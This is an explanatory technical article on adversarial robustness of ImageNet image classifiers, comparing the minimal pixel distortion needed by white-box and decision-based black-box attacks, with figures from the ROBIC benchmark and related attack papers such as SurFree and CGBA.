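# Adversarial training and the gap between white-box and black-box robustness of ImageNet models

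## What are white-box and black-box distortion, and what does their ratio tell us?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. If the classifier is a neural network, an attacker can make it output a wrong label by slightly altering the picture's pixel values in the right way, often without a person noticing the change. White-box distortion is the size of the alteration an attacker needs when they have a copy of the network. Black-box distortion is the size they need when they can only submit pictures and see the network's answers, and it is far larger. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures altered to fool it, raises both distortions by different factors, so it also changes the gap between them.

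### The classifier and its decision boundary

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs long used as a standard test for image classifiers. The ImageNet website lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images for its most-used subset, which covers 1,000 classes. Developers train classifiers on the training images and measure accuracy on the validation images.

A typical ImageNet classifier takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so the input is a list of n = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. The network uses these to compute a score for each of 1,000 classes, and its predicted label is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine how the scores depend on the pixels, until the predicted labels mostly match the true ones.

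A picture can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes. An adversarial example is a picture that lies just across the boundary from a correctly classified one, so close that a person would still give it the old label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a slight change to the pixel values. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently found in 2013 how to produce such pictures by systematic optimisation, and one of them coined the term "adversarial example".

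### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how quickly a given score rises or falls as each of the image's 150,528 pixel values changes. One backward pass through the network computes them all. Together they give the direction that moves the image away from its correct label fastest, at least over a short distance.

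A black-box attacker does not use the target's weights or gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits images, reads the model's output scores, and can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the image. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, which is much less informative because almost every small change leaves it the same unless the image is near the decision boundary. In a transfer attack, which needs few or no queries, the attacker uses white-box methods to craft a change on another model, called the surrogate, and applies it to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

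Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack when it was still in doubt whether a decision-based attack could work on large photographs. The attack starts from random noise that the model labels differently from the original photograph. It then takes small random steps, mostly sideways along the decision boundary and slightly towards the original, and keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. After many thousands of queries, the image looks like the original photograph, but the model still mislabels it.

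Researchers use "black-box" to mean different things, which can mislead anyone comparing results. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses it only for transfer attacks, whereas *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) uses it for transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks, and treats the last two, which rely on queries, as the most realistic. The four attackers described above match those in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The central measurements for adversarially trained ImageNet models come from *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) and *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021), both of which use a decision-based black-box attacker.

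People compare the two distortions because attackers can often only query a deployed model, while researchers test most defences against attackers who have full knowledge of the model. NIST considers the query-only setting the most practical, since it requires only the interface open to ordinary users. *RobustBench* (2020), the standard public ranking of robust models, assumes an attacker with full knowledge.

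### Minimal distortion

The natural measure of how well a model withstands an attack on a given picture is the smallest change that fools it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wrote this down as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where x is the picture, r the change, k the predicted label, and ‖r‖₂ the Euclidean length of r (the l2 norm), that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Geometrically, Δ(x) is the distance from the picture to the decision boundary.

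If a linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, its boundary is flat, and the shortest path from x to the boundary runs along w and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A neural network's boundary is curved, and no such formula exists for it. The DeepFool algorithm instead approximates the network as linear near the current image, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes.

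A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough to fool the network, but a smaller change might also work. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size an attack returns is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimal distortion. The bound can be very loose. On the same ImageNet network, GoogLeNet, DeepFool found changes with an average length of 0.19% of the picture's length, while the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much.

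A model's decision boundary is the same whoever is attacking. White-box distortion is an estimate, usually a good one, of the distance to that boundary. Black-box distortion measures how close to the original picture an attacker can get before the queries run out, and it is larger because the attacker does not know which way to change the picture. With enough queries, the difference nearly disappears. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack to convergence on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, using about 1.2 million queries per picture, and its median distortion was only about 15% above DeepFool's. A black-box distortion should therefore be reported with its query budget. ROBIC allows 5,000 queries per picture, and Rahmati and colleagues report how the distortion changes as the budget grows.

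### Units

Maho and colleagues measure distortion in ROBIC as the root mean square change per pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale:

D = ‖r‖₂ / √n.

If every value in the picture moves up or down by exactly 3 grey levels, D is 3. White-box distortions well below 1 fool most ordinary models. D can be below 1 even though pixel values are whole numbers, because it averages the squared changes over all the values in the picture. For example, if one value in a hundred changes by one grey level, the smallest possible change, and the rest stay the same, the mean squared change is 1/100 and D is its square root, 0.1. In a picture of the usual size, one value in a hundred is about 1,500 of the 150,528 values.

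Many attacks produce fractional pixel values. A change of 0.1 grey levels to every value would also have D = 0.1, but it would disappear when the image was converted back to an ordinary file, so ROBIC rounds to whole numbers before measuring anything.

Other papers give the l2 norm, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This norm equals D multiplied by √n / 255, or about 1.52D for n = 150,528. A distortion of 0.1 equals an l2 norm of about 0.15, and the l2 norm of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use as the reference budget for ImageNet equals a distortion of about 1.97. Some papers instead limit the largest change to any single value (the l∞ norm), which can't be converted exactly to D. Their customary ImageNet limit of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four grey levels, so D can be at most 4. Maho and colleagues warn that some models rescale their inputs to run from −1 to 1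 or from −3 to 3, and that distortions measured after that step are not comparable between models.

### Why not simply count successes?

Papers more often fix a distortion budget and report the attack success rate, which *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines as the share of images on which the attack changes the model's label. The two approaches need different algorithms. *AttackBench* (2024) explains that a fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging change within the budget, while a minimum-norm attack has the harder task of finding the smallest change that alters the label.

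A success rate is easy to understand, but it leaves out how much distortion the attack needed. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and an attack fools one model on every image at a distortion of 0.1 and another only at 0.4. The success rate is 100% for both, although the second model withstands four times as much distortion. Rankings based on success rates also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l∞ budget for ten adversarially trained ImageNet models, every model moved by at least two places.

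Success rates at a fixed distortion budget are especially unsuited to comparing white-box with black-box attacks, because the two need such different distortions that one budget rarely suits both. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) measured the distortion each kind of attack needed to fool CoaT-Lite Small, an ImageNet model with no adversarial training, on half the images. The white-box attacks needed 0.19 and the decision-based black-box attacks 9.7. The reference budget of 1.97 is ten times the first figure and about a fifth of the second. Success rates at that budget would be above 50% for the white-box attacks and below 50% for the black-box attacks, but they would not show how far apart the required distortions are.

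Minimal distortions differ from image to image, so a study has to summarize them as one number per model, such as the median. ROBIC instead uses the half-distortion, the distortion at which an attack has halved the model's original accuracy.

### The distortion ratio and the robustness gain

Dividing one distortion by the other gives the distortion ratio of a model:

R = D(black-box) / D(white-box).

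R compares two attackers on the same model. For CoaT-Lite Small, R is 9.7 / 0.19, or about 51, so an attacker without the weights has to change the picture about 51 times as much as an attacker who has them.

The robustness gain compares two models under one attack. Rahmati and colleagues define it as the distortion that fools the adversarially trained network divided by the distortion that fools the ordinary one:

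g = D(trained) / D(ordinary).

White-box and black-box attacks each have their own gain, and the black-box gain varies with the query budget. Both networks should have the same architecture, or the gain g will reflect differences in design as well as training.

The two quantities are linked. By the definition of g, each distortion of the trained model equals the ordinary model's distortion times the gain for that attack. Putting this into the definition of R gives

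R(trained) = [D(ordinary, black-box) × g(black-box)] / [D(ordinary, white-box) × g(white-box)],

and therefore

R(trained) = R(ordinary) × g(black-box) / g(white-box).

This follows from algebra and holds exactly if all the figures come from the same attacks, query budget and summary over images. It fails if someone computes R for each image and then averages, because an average of quotients is not the quotient of the averages. R falls whenever the white-box gain exceeds the black-box gain.

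So a lower R is compatible with very different models, as these invented figures show:

| Model | White-box distortion | Black-box distortion | R | White-box gain | Black-box gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 3 | 30 | – | – |
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | 9 | 30 | 3 | 3 |

Models A and B both have a third of the ordinary model's ratio, but A is the better model. Its white-box distortion is six times the ordinary model's and its black-box distortion is twice as large, so it is harder to fool with either attack. Model B has the same white-box distortion as the ordinary model but only a third of its black-box distortion, so it is easier to fool with queries. Model C is three times as robust as the ordinary model to both attacks, yet has the same ratio. To judge whether a lower R is good or bad, we therefore need to know which of the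 two distortions changed.

Gradient masking can also lower R without any real change in the model's robustness. It occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for white-box attacks, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Brendel and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, an early defence that left the network's gradients close to zero. On a network for handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method failed outright after distillation, but the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the same network with a distortion only about 8% larger than before. Relying on the failed attack would have given an enormous white-box distortion and a ratio near zero. Since no attacker can fool a model without crossing the boundary, a measured R below 1 means that a smaller change exists than the one the white-box attack found.

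## How are the two distortions measured, and how much do they depend on the attack?

ROBIC runs one white-box and one black-box attack on the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images and summarizes each attack's results as a single distortion value. The black-box value depends much more on the attack than the white-box one does. A later black-box attack with the same number of queries lowers it by almost half, and a larger query budget lowers it further.

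### From 1,000 images to one number

Most attacks have settings, such as a step size, and a badly chosen setting can make a model look far more robust than it is. Maho and colleagues therefore use what they call "best effort" mode, in which they look separately for each image for the settings that fool the model with the smallest distortion. The search multiplies the computing time, so they favour attacks with few settings.

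ROBIC rounds white-box results to whole pixel values once, after the attack finishes. In black-box attacks, it rounds at every step, which worked better in tests.

From the distortions of the individual images, Maho and colleagues draw a curve η(D), the accuracy the model keeps when the attacker may change each image by a distortion of up to D. At D = 0 this is the ordinary accuracy, and it falls towards zero as D grows. Across many models and attacks they noticed the same shape, an exponential decay:

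η(D) = η(0) · e^(−λD).

Here λ is a constant for a given model and attack, and a large λ means a fragile model. The formula fits the measured curves closely, with an average coefficient of determination of 99%, where 100% would be a perfect fit. Setting η(D) equal to half of η(0) gives the half-distortion:

D½ = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ.

The half-distortion works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, in that accuracy halves with each additional half-distortion. The ResNet-50 from torchvision, a library of ready-trained networks, has an accuracy of 77.9% and a white-box half-distortion of 0.10, so λ = 0.693 / 0.10 = 6.93. At a distortion of 0.2, its accuracy is 77.9% × e^(−6.93 × 0.2), or 19.5%. Halving 77.9% twice gives the same result, since 0.2 is two half-distortions. At 0.3, the accuracy is 9.7%.

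When accuracy has halved, the attack has fooled half of the images that the model originally classified correctly. The half-distortion is therefore the median minimal distortion over those images, and we can compare it with medians from other papers. For an exponential curve, the mean is 1/λ, about 1.44 times the half-distortion, so models will seem more robust in a paper that reports means than in one that reports medians.

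The half-distortion is relative to the starting accuracy, so a model with 60% accuracy can score as well as one with 80%. A success rate at a fixed budget would mix accuracy with robustness. The half-distortion doesn't quite separate them either, because it covers only the images a model gets right, and a less accurate model gets fewer right, presumably the easier ones.

ROBIC rounds its figures to two decimals, which matters when the white-box value is small. One ResNet-50 has a white-box half-distortion of 0.10, which could be anything from 0.095 to 0.105. Its black-box half-distortion is 2.77, so its distortion ratio R is between about 26 and 29.

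### The white-box attack

ROBIC measures the white-box distortion with Boundary Projection (BP), an attack introduced by Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) in *Walking on the Edge*. They noticed that earlier attacks tend to step back and forth across the decision boundary and settle slowly. BP instead crosses the boundary quickly in a first stage, then moves along it in a second.

In the first stage, BP starts at the original image and follows the gradient in the direction that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label fastest. The steps get longer until the predicted label changes. By then the image has usually moved further than necessary.

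The second stage reduces the distortion. If the image is still misclassified, BP makes the distortion slightly smaller by moving the image at right angles to the gradient. This barely changes the model's confidence in the correct label, so the image moves along the boundary towards the original and mostly stays misclassified. If the model returns to the correct label, BP moves the image along the gradient again, to a slightly larger distortion. The corrections shrink as the attack nears its last step.

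Maho and colleagues changed only how BP sets its first-stage step size. The original uses the same step size for every image, which is too large for images near the boundary and too small for distant ones. Their version estimates each image's distance to the boundary with the linear formula behind DeepFool, dividing the loss by the length of its gradient. It then sets the step size so that the image would cover that distance in the first third of the available steps.

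Zhang and colleagues gave BP and several earlier attacks 100 gradient computations per image on InceptionV3, an ImageNet network, and measured the mean l2 norm (with pixel values from 0 to 1):

- I-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, needed 4.90.
- PGD, which takes gradient steps inside a fixed distortion budget, needed 1.85, even though they tried several budgets and kept the smallest success for each image.
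- DDN, the best of the earlier attacks, needed 0.43.
- BP needed 0.28.

With only 20 gradient computations, BP reached a distortion of 0.35 and DDN reached 1.18. White-box distortion also depends on the attack's budget, counted in gradient computations, but BP's distortion drops by only a fifth when that budget grows fivefold.

Rounding can spoil results at this scale. When Zhang and colleagues rounded BP's images only at the end of the attack, the mean distortion rose from 0.28 to 1.43. Rounding erases changes of less than half a grey level and enlarges slightly bigger ones to a full level. Rounding at every step lets the attack correct for these errors, and BP also adapts the length of its steps. ROBIC rounds at the end, as an earlier paper by Bonnet, Furon and Bas recommends, but it seems to have avoided this increase, since ResNet-50's half-distortion of 0.10 equals an l2 norm of only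 0.15.

### The black-box attack

ROBIC's decision-based attack is SurFree, which Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, designed for small query budgets. Three leading attacks of the time, HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA, spend many of their queries on estimating a gradient. They submit slightly altered copies of an image on the boundary, see which copies change the label, and infer which way the boundary faces. Meanwhile the adversarial example itself doesn't improve. SurFree estimates no gradients and uses the queries to try more directions. It works like this:

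1. Add noise to the original image until the label changes, then search along the straight line between the two images for a point b on the boundary. Call its distance from the original d.
2. Pick a random direction at right angles to that line. The line and the direction together span a plane, a flat two-dimensional slice through image space.
3. In this plane, take the circle whose diameter runs from the original to b. A point on the circle at an angle θ from the line is at a distance of d · cos θ from the original, so every point on it is closer than b.
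4. Test points on the circle at 30, 20 and 10 degrees on either side, largest angles first. At the first wrong label, stop and use a binary search to refine the angle. The result becomes the new b.
5. If all the tests fail, drop the direction, reduce the angles by 2% and try another direction.

If the boundary is nearly flat, the circle is the right place to search. A flat boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, and the point on that line closest to the original image is where a perpendicular from the image meets it. That point lies on the circle, because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle (Thales's theorem). SurFree therefore gets the best available improvement from each plane, but it may be small. Turning 30 degrees from the current direction reduces the distortion by 13%, and turning 10 degrees reduces it by only 1.5%. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction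 rarely points the right way, so the attack needs to try many.

The choice of random directions also makes a large difference. SurFree builds them from the lower-frequency half of the wave patterns that JPEG compression uses, and scales them to the content of the image. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, this gave a mean l2 norm of 10.2 after 1,000 queries, compared with 17.2 for directions drawn pixel by pixel.

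### How firm was the choice of attacks?

Attacking every image in a large test set takes time, and Maho and colleagues wanted a benchmark fast enough to use on many models. Their benchmark, ROBIC, uses two attacks and takes 43 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 200 seconds for the older RobustVision benchmark, which uses 11. Using one attack of each kind is reliable only if no other attack would do much better, and they checked this on one network, an EfficientNet.

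In the white-box check, BP, PGD and CW (an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises distortion and the model's confidence in the correct label together) all reached the same half-distortion when they had enough gradient computations, though BP needed the fewest. Because the three algorithms are quite different, this shared value is probably close to the true distance, unless the same problem affects all three.

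Of the black-box attacks, SurFree and RayS (which minimises the l∞ norm) stopped improving within 3,000 queries, while GeoDA and QEBA were still improving at 5,000. SurFree produced by far the lowest distortion, so Maho and colleagues chose it and set the budget at 5,000 queries to be safe.

An attack can stop improving while it is still far from the nearest point of the boundary. RayS, for example, levelled off at a much higher distortion than SurFree. SurFree's plateau is therefore weak evidence that a black-box attacker could not have found a smaller change.

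SurFree's lead also depends on the network and the query budget. In the original *SurFree* experiments on ResNet-18, QEBA overtook it at about 3,750 queries, and by 10,000 queries QEBA's mean l2 norm was 2.09 against SurFree's 2.72. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) compares attacks on a Vision Transformer, which has a very different design. After 10,000 queries, the mean was 6.30 for SurFree, 5.64 for HopSkipJump and 4.57 for Sign-OPT, another attack. An attack chosen for its performance on EfficientNet may well be further from the best available on some networks than on others, which would distort comparisons between them.

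### Better attacks and more queries

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest like-for-like test of ROBIC's black-box figures. Its attack searches along the same kind of semicircle as SurFree, but in a better plane, because it uses an estimate of the normal to the decision boundary instead of a random direction. SurFree was designed to avoid the queries that this estimate requires.

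Reza and colleagues attacked PyTorch's ready-trained ResNet-50, presumably the same torchvision network that ROBIC covers, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Their results, converted from median l2 norms to root mean square grey levels, are:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.82 | 4.25 | 2.47 | 1.64 | 1.18 |
| GeoDA | 5.53 | 3.10 | 2.33 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
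| SurFree | 5.55 | 2.91 | 1.74 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| CGBA | 3.96 | 1.68 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

At ROBIC's budget of 5,000 queries, CGBA needs 46% less distortion than SurFree. ROBIC's figures for this network give R = 2.77 / 0.10, or about 28. If CGBA lowered the black-box figure in the same proportion under ROBIC's rules, R would be about 15, and with 20,000 queries it would be about 6. The network is the same in all three cases, so R depends on the attack and the query budget as well as the model.

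Comparisons between models may depend less on the attack than the ratios themselves do. If one attack is better than another by the same factor on every model, switching to it shrinks all the ratios by that factor without changing their order. CGBA's advantage over SurFree at 5,000 queries is 45% on VGG16, an older network, almost the same as on ResNet-50. Reza and colleagues also found CGBA well ahead on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, in a smaller test with 200 images. If its advantage there differs from its advantage on ordinary networks, switching from SurFree to CGBA would also change how much adversarial training seems to narrow the gap.

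The table's results differ from ROBIC's in two ways. SurFree's distortion at 5,000 queries is 1.74 in the table and 2.77 in ROBIC. In the table, it also falls another 63% between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, whereas Maho and colleagues saw it settle within 3,000 queries on EfficientNet.

Rounding is the most obvious possible explanation, since ROBIC rounds at every step and Reza and colleagues mention no rounding. The rounding errors themselves are too small to matter much. Their root mean square is about 0.29 grey levels (1/√12), and because independent errors add as squares, they would raise 1.74 only to about 1.76. But rounding at every step could also block the fine moves that SurFree needs late in the attack, which would account for both differences. In that case CGBA might stall too, and ROBIC's ratios would have shrunk less than the estimates above. Neither group tested this, and the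 image samples also differ.

On small images, several attacks reach nearly the same distortion when given enough queries. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker has 3,072 values to search through, about a fiftieth of the ImageNet number. In the supplement to *CGBA*, three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network have similar median l2 norms after 20,000 queries, at 0.135 for CGBA and 0.140 for both SurFree and HopSkipJump. GeoDA's is much larger, at 1.1. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's distortion is still three times CGBA's after the same number of queries. At least some of these attacks are clearly still far from the nearest point on the boundary, so part of the measured gap on ImageNet exists because the search is unfinished.

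Attacks published since CGBA are harder to use here because their designers tested them under other conditions. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) introduces CDBA, which adapts its search path to the boundary's curvature. Sun tested it with a target, meaning the model must output one particular wrong label. After 1,000 queries, the mean l2 norm was 62.8, less than 2% below that of CGBA-H, the targeted version of CGBA. Targeted attacks need far more distortion than untargeted ones. For CGBA-H on ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries, Reza and colleagues report a median of 56.0 with a target and 5.8 without. We can therefore infer little about ROBIC's untargeted ratios from CDBA's result or from *GuidedRay* (2026), which is also a targeted attack.

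*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) introduces an attack that needs few queries. The attack starts from a pattern that resembles the frequencies in the image, to which networks tend to be sensitive. It then flips the sign of the change in whole blocks of the pattern and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. Within 50 queries it fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of images, against 22.5% for the best earlier attack. By 3,000 queries the rates were 100% and 99%.

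These success rates are for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 12.75 grey levels, so the distortion can be more than four times ROBIC's black-box half-distortion for ResNet-50. An attack can succeed every time within this limit without finding a small change. Liu and colleagues report that their attack also does better than earlier ones under l2 limits, but they again measure success rates and queries, which don't give a distortion ratio.

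### Attackers who bring their own models

All the attackers so far start with only the target's labels. A real attacker can also download other networks, and this lowers black-box distortion more than any of the improvements above. Prior-OPT, the attack introduced in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, computes gradients on these other networks, called surrogate models. It queries the target to estimate how useful each gradient is, combines the useful ones with an estimate from random directions, and moves in the resulting direction. It is still a black-box attack because it never uses the target's weights.

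With 5,000 queries against ResNet-101, Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate network, needed a mean l2 distortion of 8.98. Prior-OPT needed 2.84 with one surrogate and 1.88 with five. In this comparison, using five surrogates reduces the black-box distortion, and therefore R, by a factor of almost five.

How much the hints help depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Against the Vision Transformer, a ResNet-50 surrogate didn't help. The mean distortion was 8.85 with it, compared with 8.56 for Sign-OPT without it. Adding ConViT, whose design is closer to the target's, lowered the mean to 4.93. ROBIC's black-box figure applies to an attacker without surrogates, which is probably an optimistic assumption for defenders of common architectures.

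### When the white-box figure is wrong

Weak black-box attacks make R too high, and weak white-box attacks make it too low. Gradient masking also makes R too low, even with a good white-box attack. A defence may mask gradients by including a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding the input, or by adding random noise that changes the gradient's direction each time it is computed.

BP rescales every gradient to the same length, which partly protects it from gradient masking. Very small gradients, like those that defensive distillation produces, should do no harm as long as they aren't exactly zero. Rescaling doesn't help when gradients point in the wrong direction. Such gradients would also mislead PGD and CW, so the agreement of these two attacks with BP on EfficientNet doesn't guarantee that BP is reliable on a model that masks its gradients.

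Suppose someone modified torchvision's ResNet-50 so that BP needed a distortion of 1.0 instead of 0.10, without moving the model's boundary. The black-box figure would still be 2.77, so R would fall from 28 to 2.8. A real tenfold gain in white-box robustness would produce the same numbers if the black-box figure did not change.

An R below 1 means that the black-box attack beat the white-box one, which is a sign of masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made this a standard test for masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

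An R above 1 doesn't rule out masking, but stronger black-box attacks make the test more sensitive. In the ResNet-50 example, masking could inflate the white-box distortion almost 28-fold before R dropped below 1. With CGBA and 20,000 queries, R would drop below 1 after about a sixfold inflation, if the earlier estimate is right.

AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, includes a similar check. It runs three white-box attacks and then a score-based black-box attack, trying each one only on images for which the earlier attacks failed to fool the model. A model that defeats the first three by masking its gradients still has to withstand the fourth. ROBIC keeps its two measurements separate, so users have to compare them themselves.

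Maho and colleagues note that their benchmark requires models to be differentiable and deterministic. BP needs gradients, and SurFree's binary searches go wrong if the same image can get different labels on repeated queries. These requirements exclude many defences that add noise or non-differentiable steps, which are also the defences most likely to mask gradients.

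## How large is the gap for models trained without adversarial examples?

Under ROBIC's two attacks, the 14 ordinary ImageNet models in the benchmark have distortion ratios between about 11 and 48, with a median of 28. Few other studies have measured both distortions on the same model, and their ratios vary widely, mostly because the studies use different attacks and query budgets.

### ROBIC's 16 models

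Maho and colleagues ran ROBIC on 16 pretrained networks, most of them from the torchvision and timm libraries. All 16 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The last column gives the distortion ratio R.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPN-68b | 83.8 | 0.08 | 3.82 | 48 |
| RegNetY 032 | 85.8 | 0.11 | 4.94 | 45 |
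| SEResNeXt50 | 85.9 | 0.12 | 5.01 | 42 |
| CSPResNeXt50 | 84.6 | 0.13 | 4.48 | 34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.1 | 0.09 | 2.90 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 (timm) | 80.5 | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
| ReXNet 200 | 85.4 | 0.14 | 3.89 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 77.9 | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| VGG16 | 74.9 | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |
| MixNet Large | 84.2 | 0.12 | 2.96 | 25 |
| EfficientNet EdgeTPU Small | 82.8 | 0.15 | 3.16 | 21 |
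| EfficientNet | 82.8 | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 |
| EfficientNet Noisy Student | 82.7 | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
| AlexNet | 56.8 | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| *EfficientNet AdvProp* | 84.3 | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
| *ResNet-50, adversarially trained* | 60.8 | 2.56 | 9.88 | 3.9 |

The two models in italics saw adversarial examples during training, so the averages for ordinary models leave them out.

Torchvision's ResNet-50 is typical. The white-box attack needs a distortion of 0.10 to halve its accuracy, while the black-box attack needs 2.77, which is still only about 1% of the 0 to 255 scale. If ROBIC's exponential curve holds for distortions as small as 0.10, the black-box attack lowers the accuracy only from 77.9% to 76% at that level.

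The 14 ordinary models have a mean R of 29, but Maho and colleagues give an average factor of 20 in the text of their paper. None of the obvious averages of their table equals 20. Dividing the mean black-box half-distortion by the mean white-box one gives 27, the harmonic mean of the 14 ratios is 24, and the plain mean of all 16 is 26. Rounding can't explain the difference either. Even if every white-box figure were 0.005 higher than printed, the largest error that rounding to two decimals allows, the mean R would be almost 28.

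The text also gives a factor of 10 for AdvProp, while the table gives 14. The text's factor of 4 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 matches the table. The sentence containing these factors may date from earlier measurements. Maho and colleagues revised the paper in March 2023 but changed neither the sentence nor the table. The table is the better source for a typical ratio because readers can recompute the ratio from the rows.

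The rounding error of about 5% matters more for single models. DPN-68b's ratio could be from 45 to 51 and RegNetY's from 43 to 47, so either could be higher. Most half-distortions are also estimated from about 800 correctly classified images, which adds a chance error of roughly 4%. Both errors are small compared with the fourfold spread between AlexNet and DPN-68b.

An outside measurement supports the white-box column. Rahmati and colleagues ran DeepFool on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and report an l2 norm of 0.209, which is a distortion of 0.14. They don't say whether this is a mean or a median. If it is a mean, the median under ROBIC's exponential curve would be 0.095, close to the 0.10 in the table.

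### Does robustness to one attacker predict robustness to the other?

Maho and colleagues conclude that robustness to one type of attack, white-box or black-box, does not imply robustness to the other, and the table supports this. MixNet Large and SEResNeXt50 have the same white-box half-distortion, 0.12, but their black-box half-distortions are 2.96 and 5.01. Among the 14 ordinary models, AlexNet and Noisy Student tie for the highest white-box half-distortion but have the two lowest black-box half-distortions.

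Maho and colleagues report a negative correlation, meaning that models with a high white-box figure tend to have a low black-box one, but the evidence is thin. Over the 14 ordinary models, the correlation coefficient is −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1. With so few models, it would have to be below about −0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The coefficient's sign also depends on two models, AlexNet and Noisy Student. The coefficient is −0.04 without AlexNet and +0.27 without either. Adding AdvProp to the 14 models makes it slightly positive, and also adding the adversarially trained ResNet-50 raises it to +0.87, almost entirely because that one model is so far from the others.

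Maho and colleagues name VGG16 and AdvProp as exceptions to the pattern. VGG16 is weak against both attackers, with half-distortions of 0.09 and 2.44. MobileNetV2, MixNet Large and torchvision's ResNet-50 are also below average on both, while ReXNet, EfficientNet and timm's ResNet-50 are above average on both. Only about half of the ordinary models fit a negative correlation, so it is safer to read the two figures as nearly unrelated in this sample.

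R varies so much because the white-box and black-box figures of the ordinary models don't rise and fall together. If they did, R would stay roughly constant, because the white-box figures span a factor of 2.4 and the black-box figures a similar factor of 2.3. A model can therefore combine a low white-box figure with a high black-box one. RegNetY does, and its ratio is 45.

A model's black-box half-distortion correlates more strongly with its ordinary accuracy than with its white-box half-distortion. The correlation with accuracy is +0.61, and it rises to +0.66 without AlexNet, so AlexNet's very low accuracy doesn't explain it. The two most accurate models, SEResNeXt50 and RegNetY, also have the two highest black-box half-distortions. Noisy Student is the clearest exception, with an accuracy of 82.7% and a black-box half-distortion of only 2.37.

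Maho and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, in which white-box distortion shows how close natural images are to the decision boundary and black-box distortion shows how complex the boundary is. Their paper's conclusion swaps the two meanings, which looks like a mistake, because white-box distortion is by definition an estimate of the distance to the boundary. ROBIC doesn't measure the boundary's shape, so its results can't test the explanation.

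### An independent measurement: CoaT-Lite Small

Most newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. ROBIC includes no transformers, but in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho and colleagues attacked 48 ImageNet models, many of them transformers. They report both distortions for one, CoaT-Lite Small, a transformer that also uses convolutions.

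They used 100 images that all 48 models classify correctly. On each image they ran four white-box attacks (BP, DeepFool, PGD and I-FGSM) and three black-box attacks (SurFree, RayS and GeoDA) with 2,000 queries each, and kept the smallest white-box distortion and the smallest black-box distortion. This makes the results depend less on any one attack, which might fail on an unusual design. The results for CoaT-Lite Small are the 0.19 (white-box) and 9.7 (black-box) given earlier, a ratio of about 51.

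The white-box figure is at the upper end of ROBIC's range. The black-box figure is almost twice the highest that ROBIC found for an ordinary model. The smaller query budget may explain part of the difference. Maho and colleagues considered 2,000 queries enough for the attacks to converge, but GeoDA, one of the three attacks, was still improving at 5,000 in ROBIC's tests on EfficientNet. R would match ROBIC's mean of 29 only if more queries lowered CoaT-Lite's black-box figure to about 5.5.

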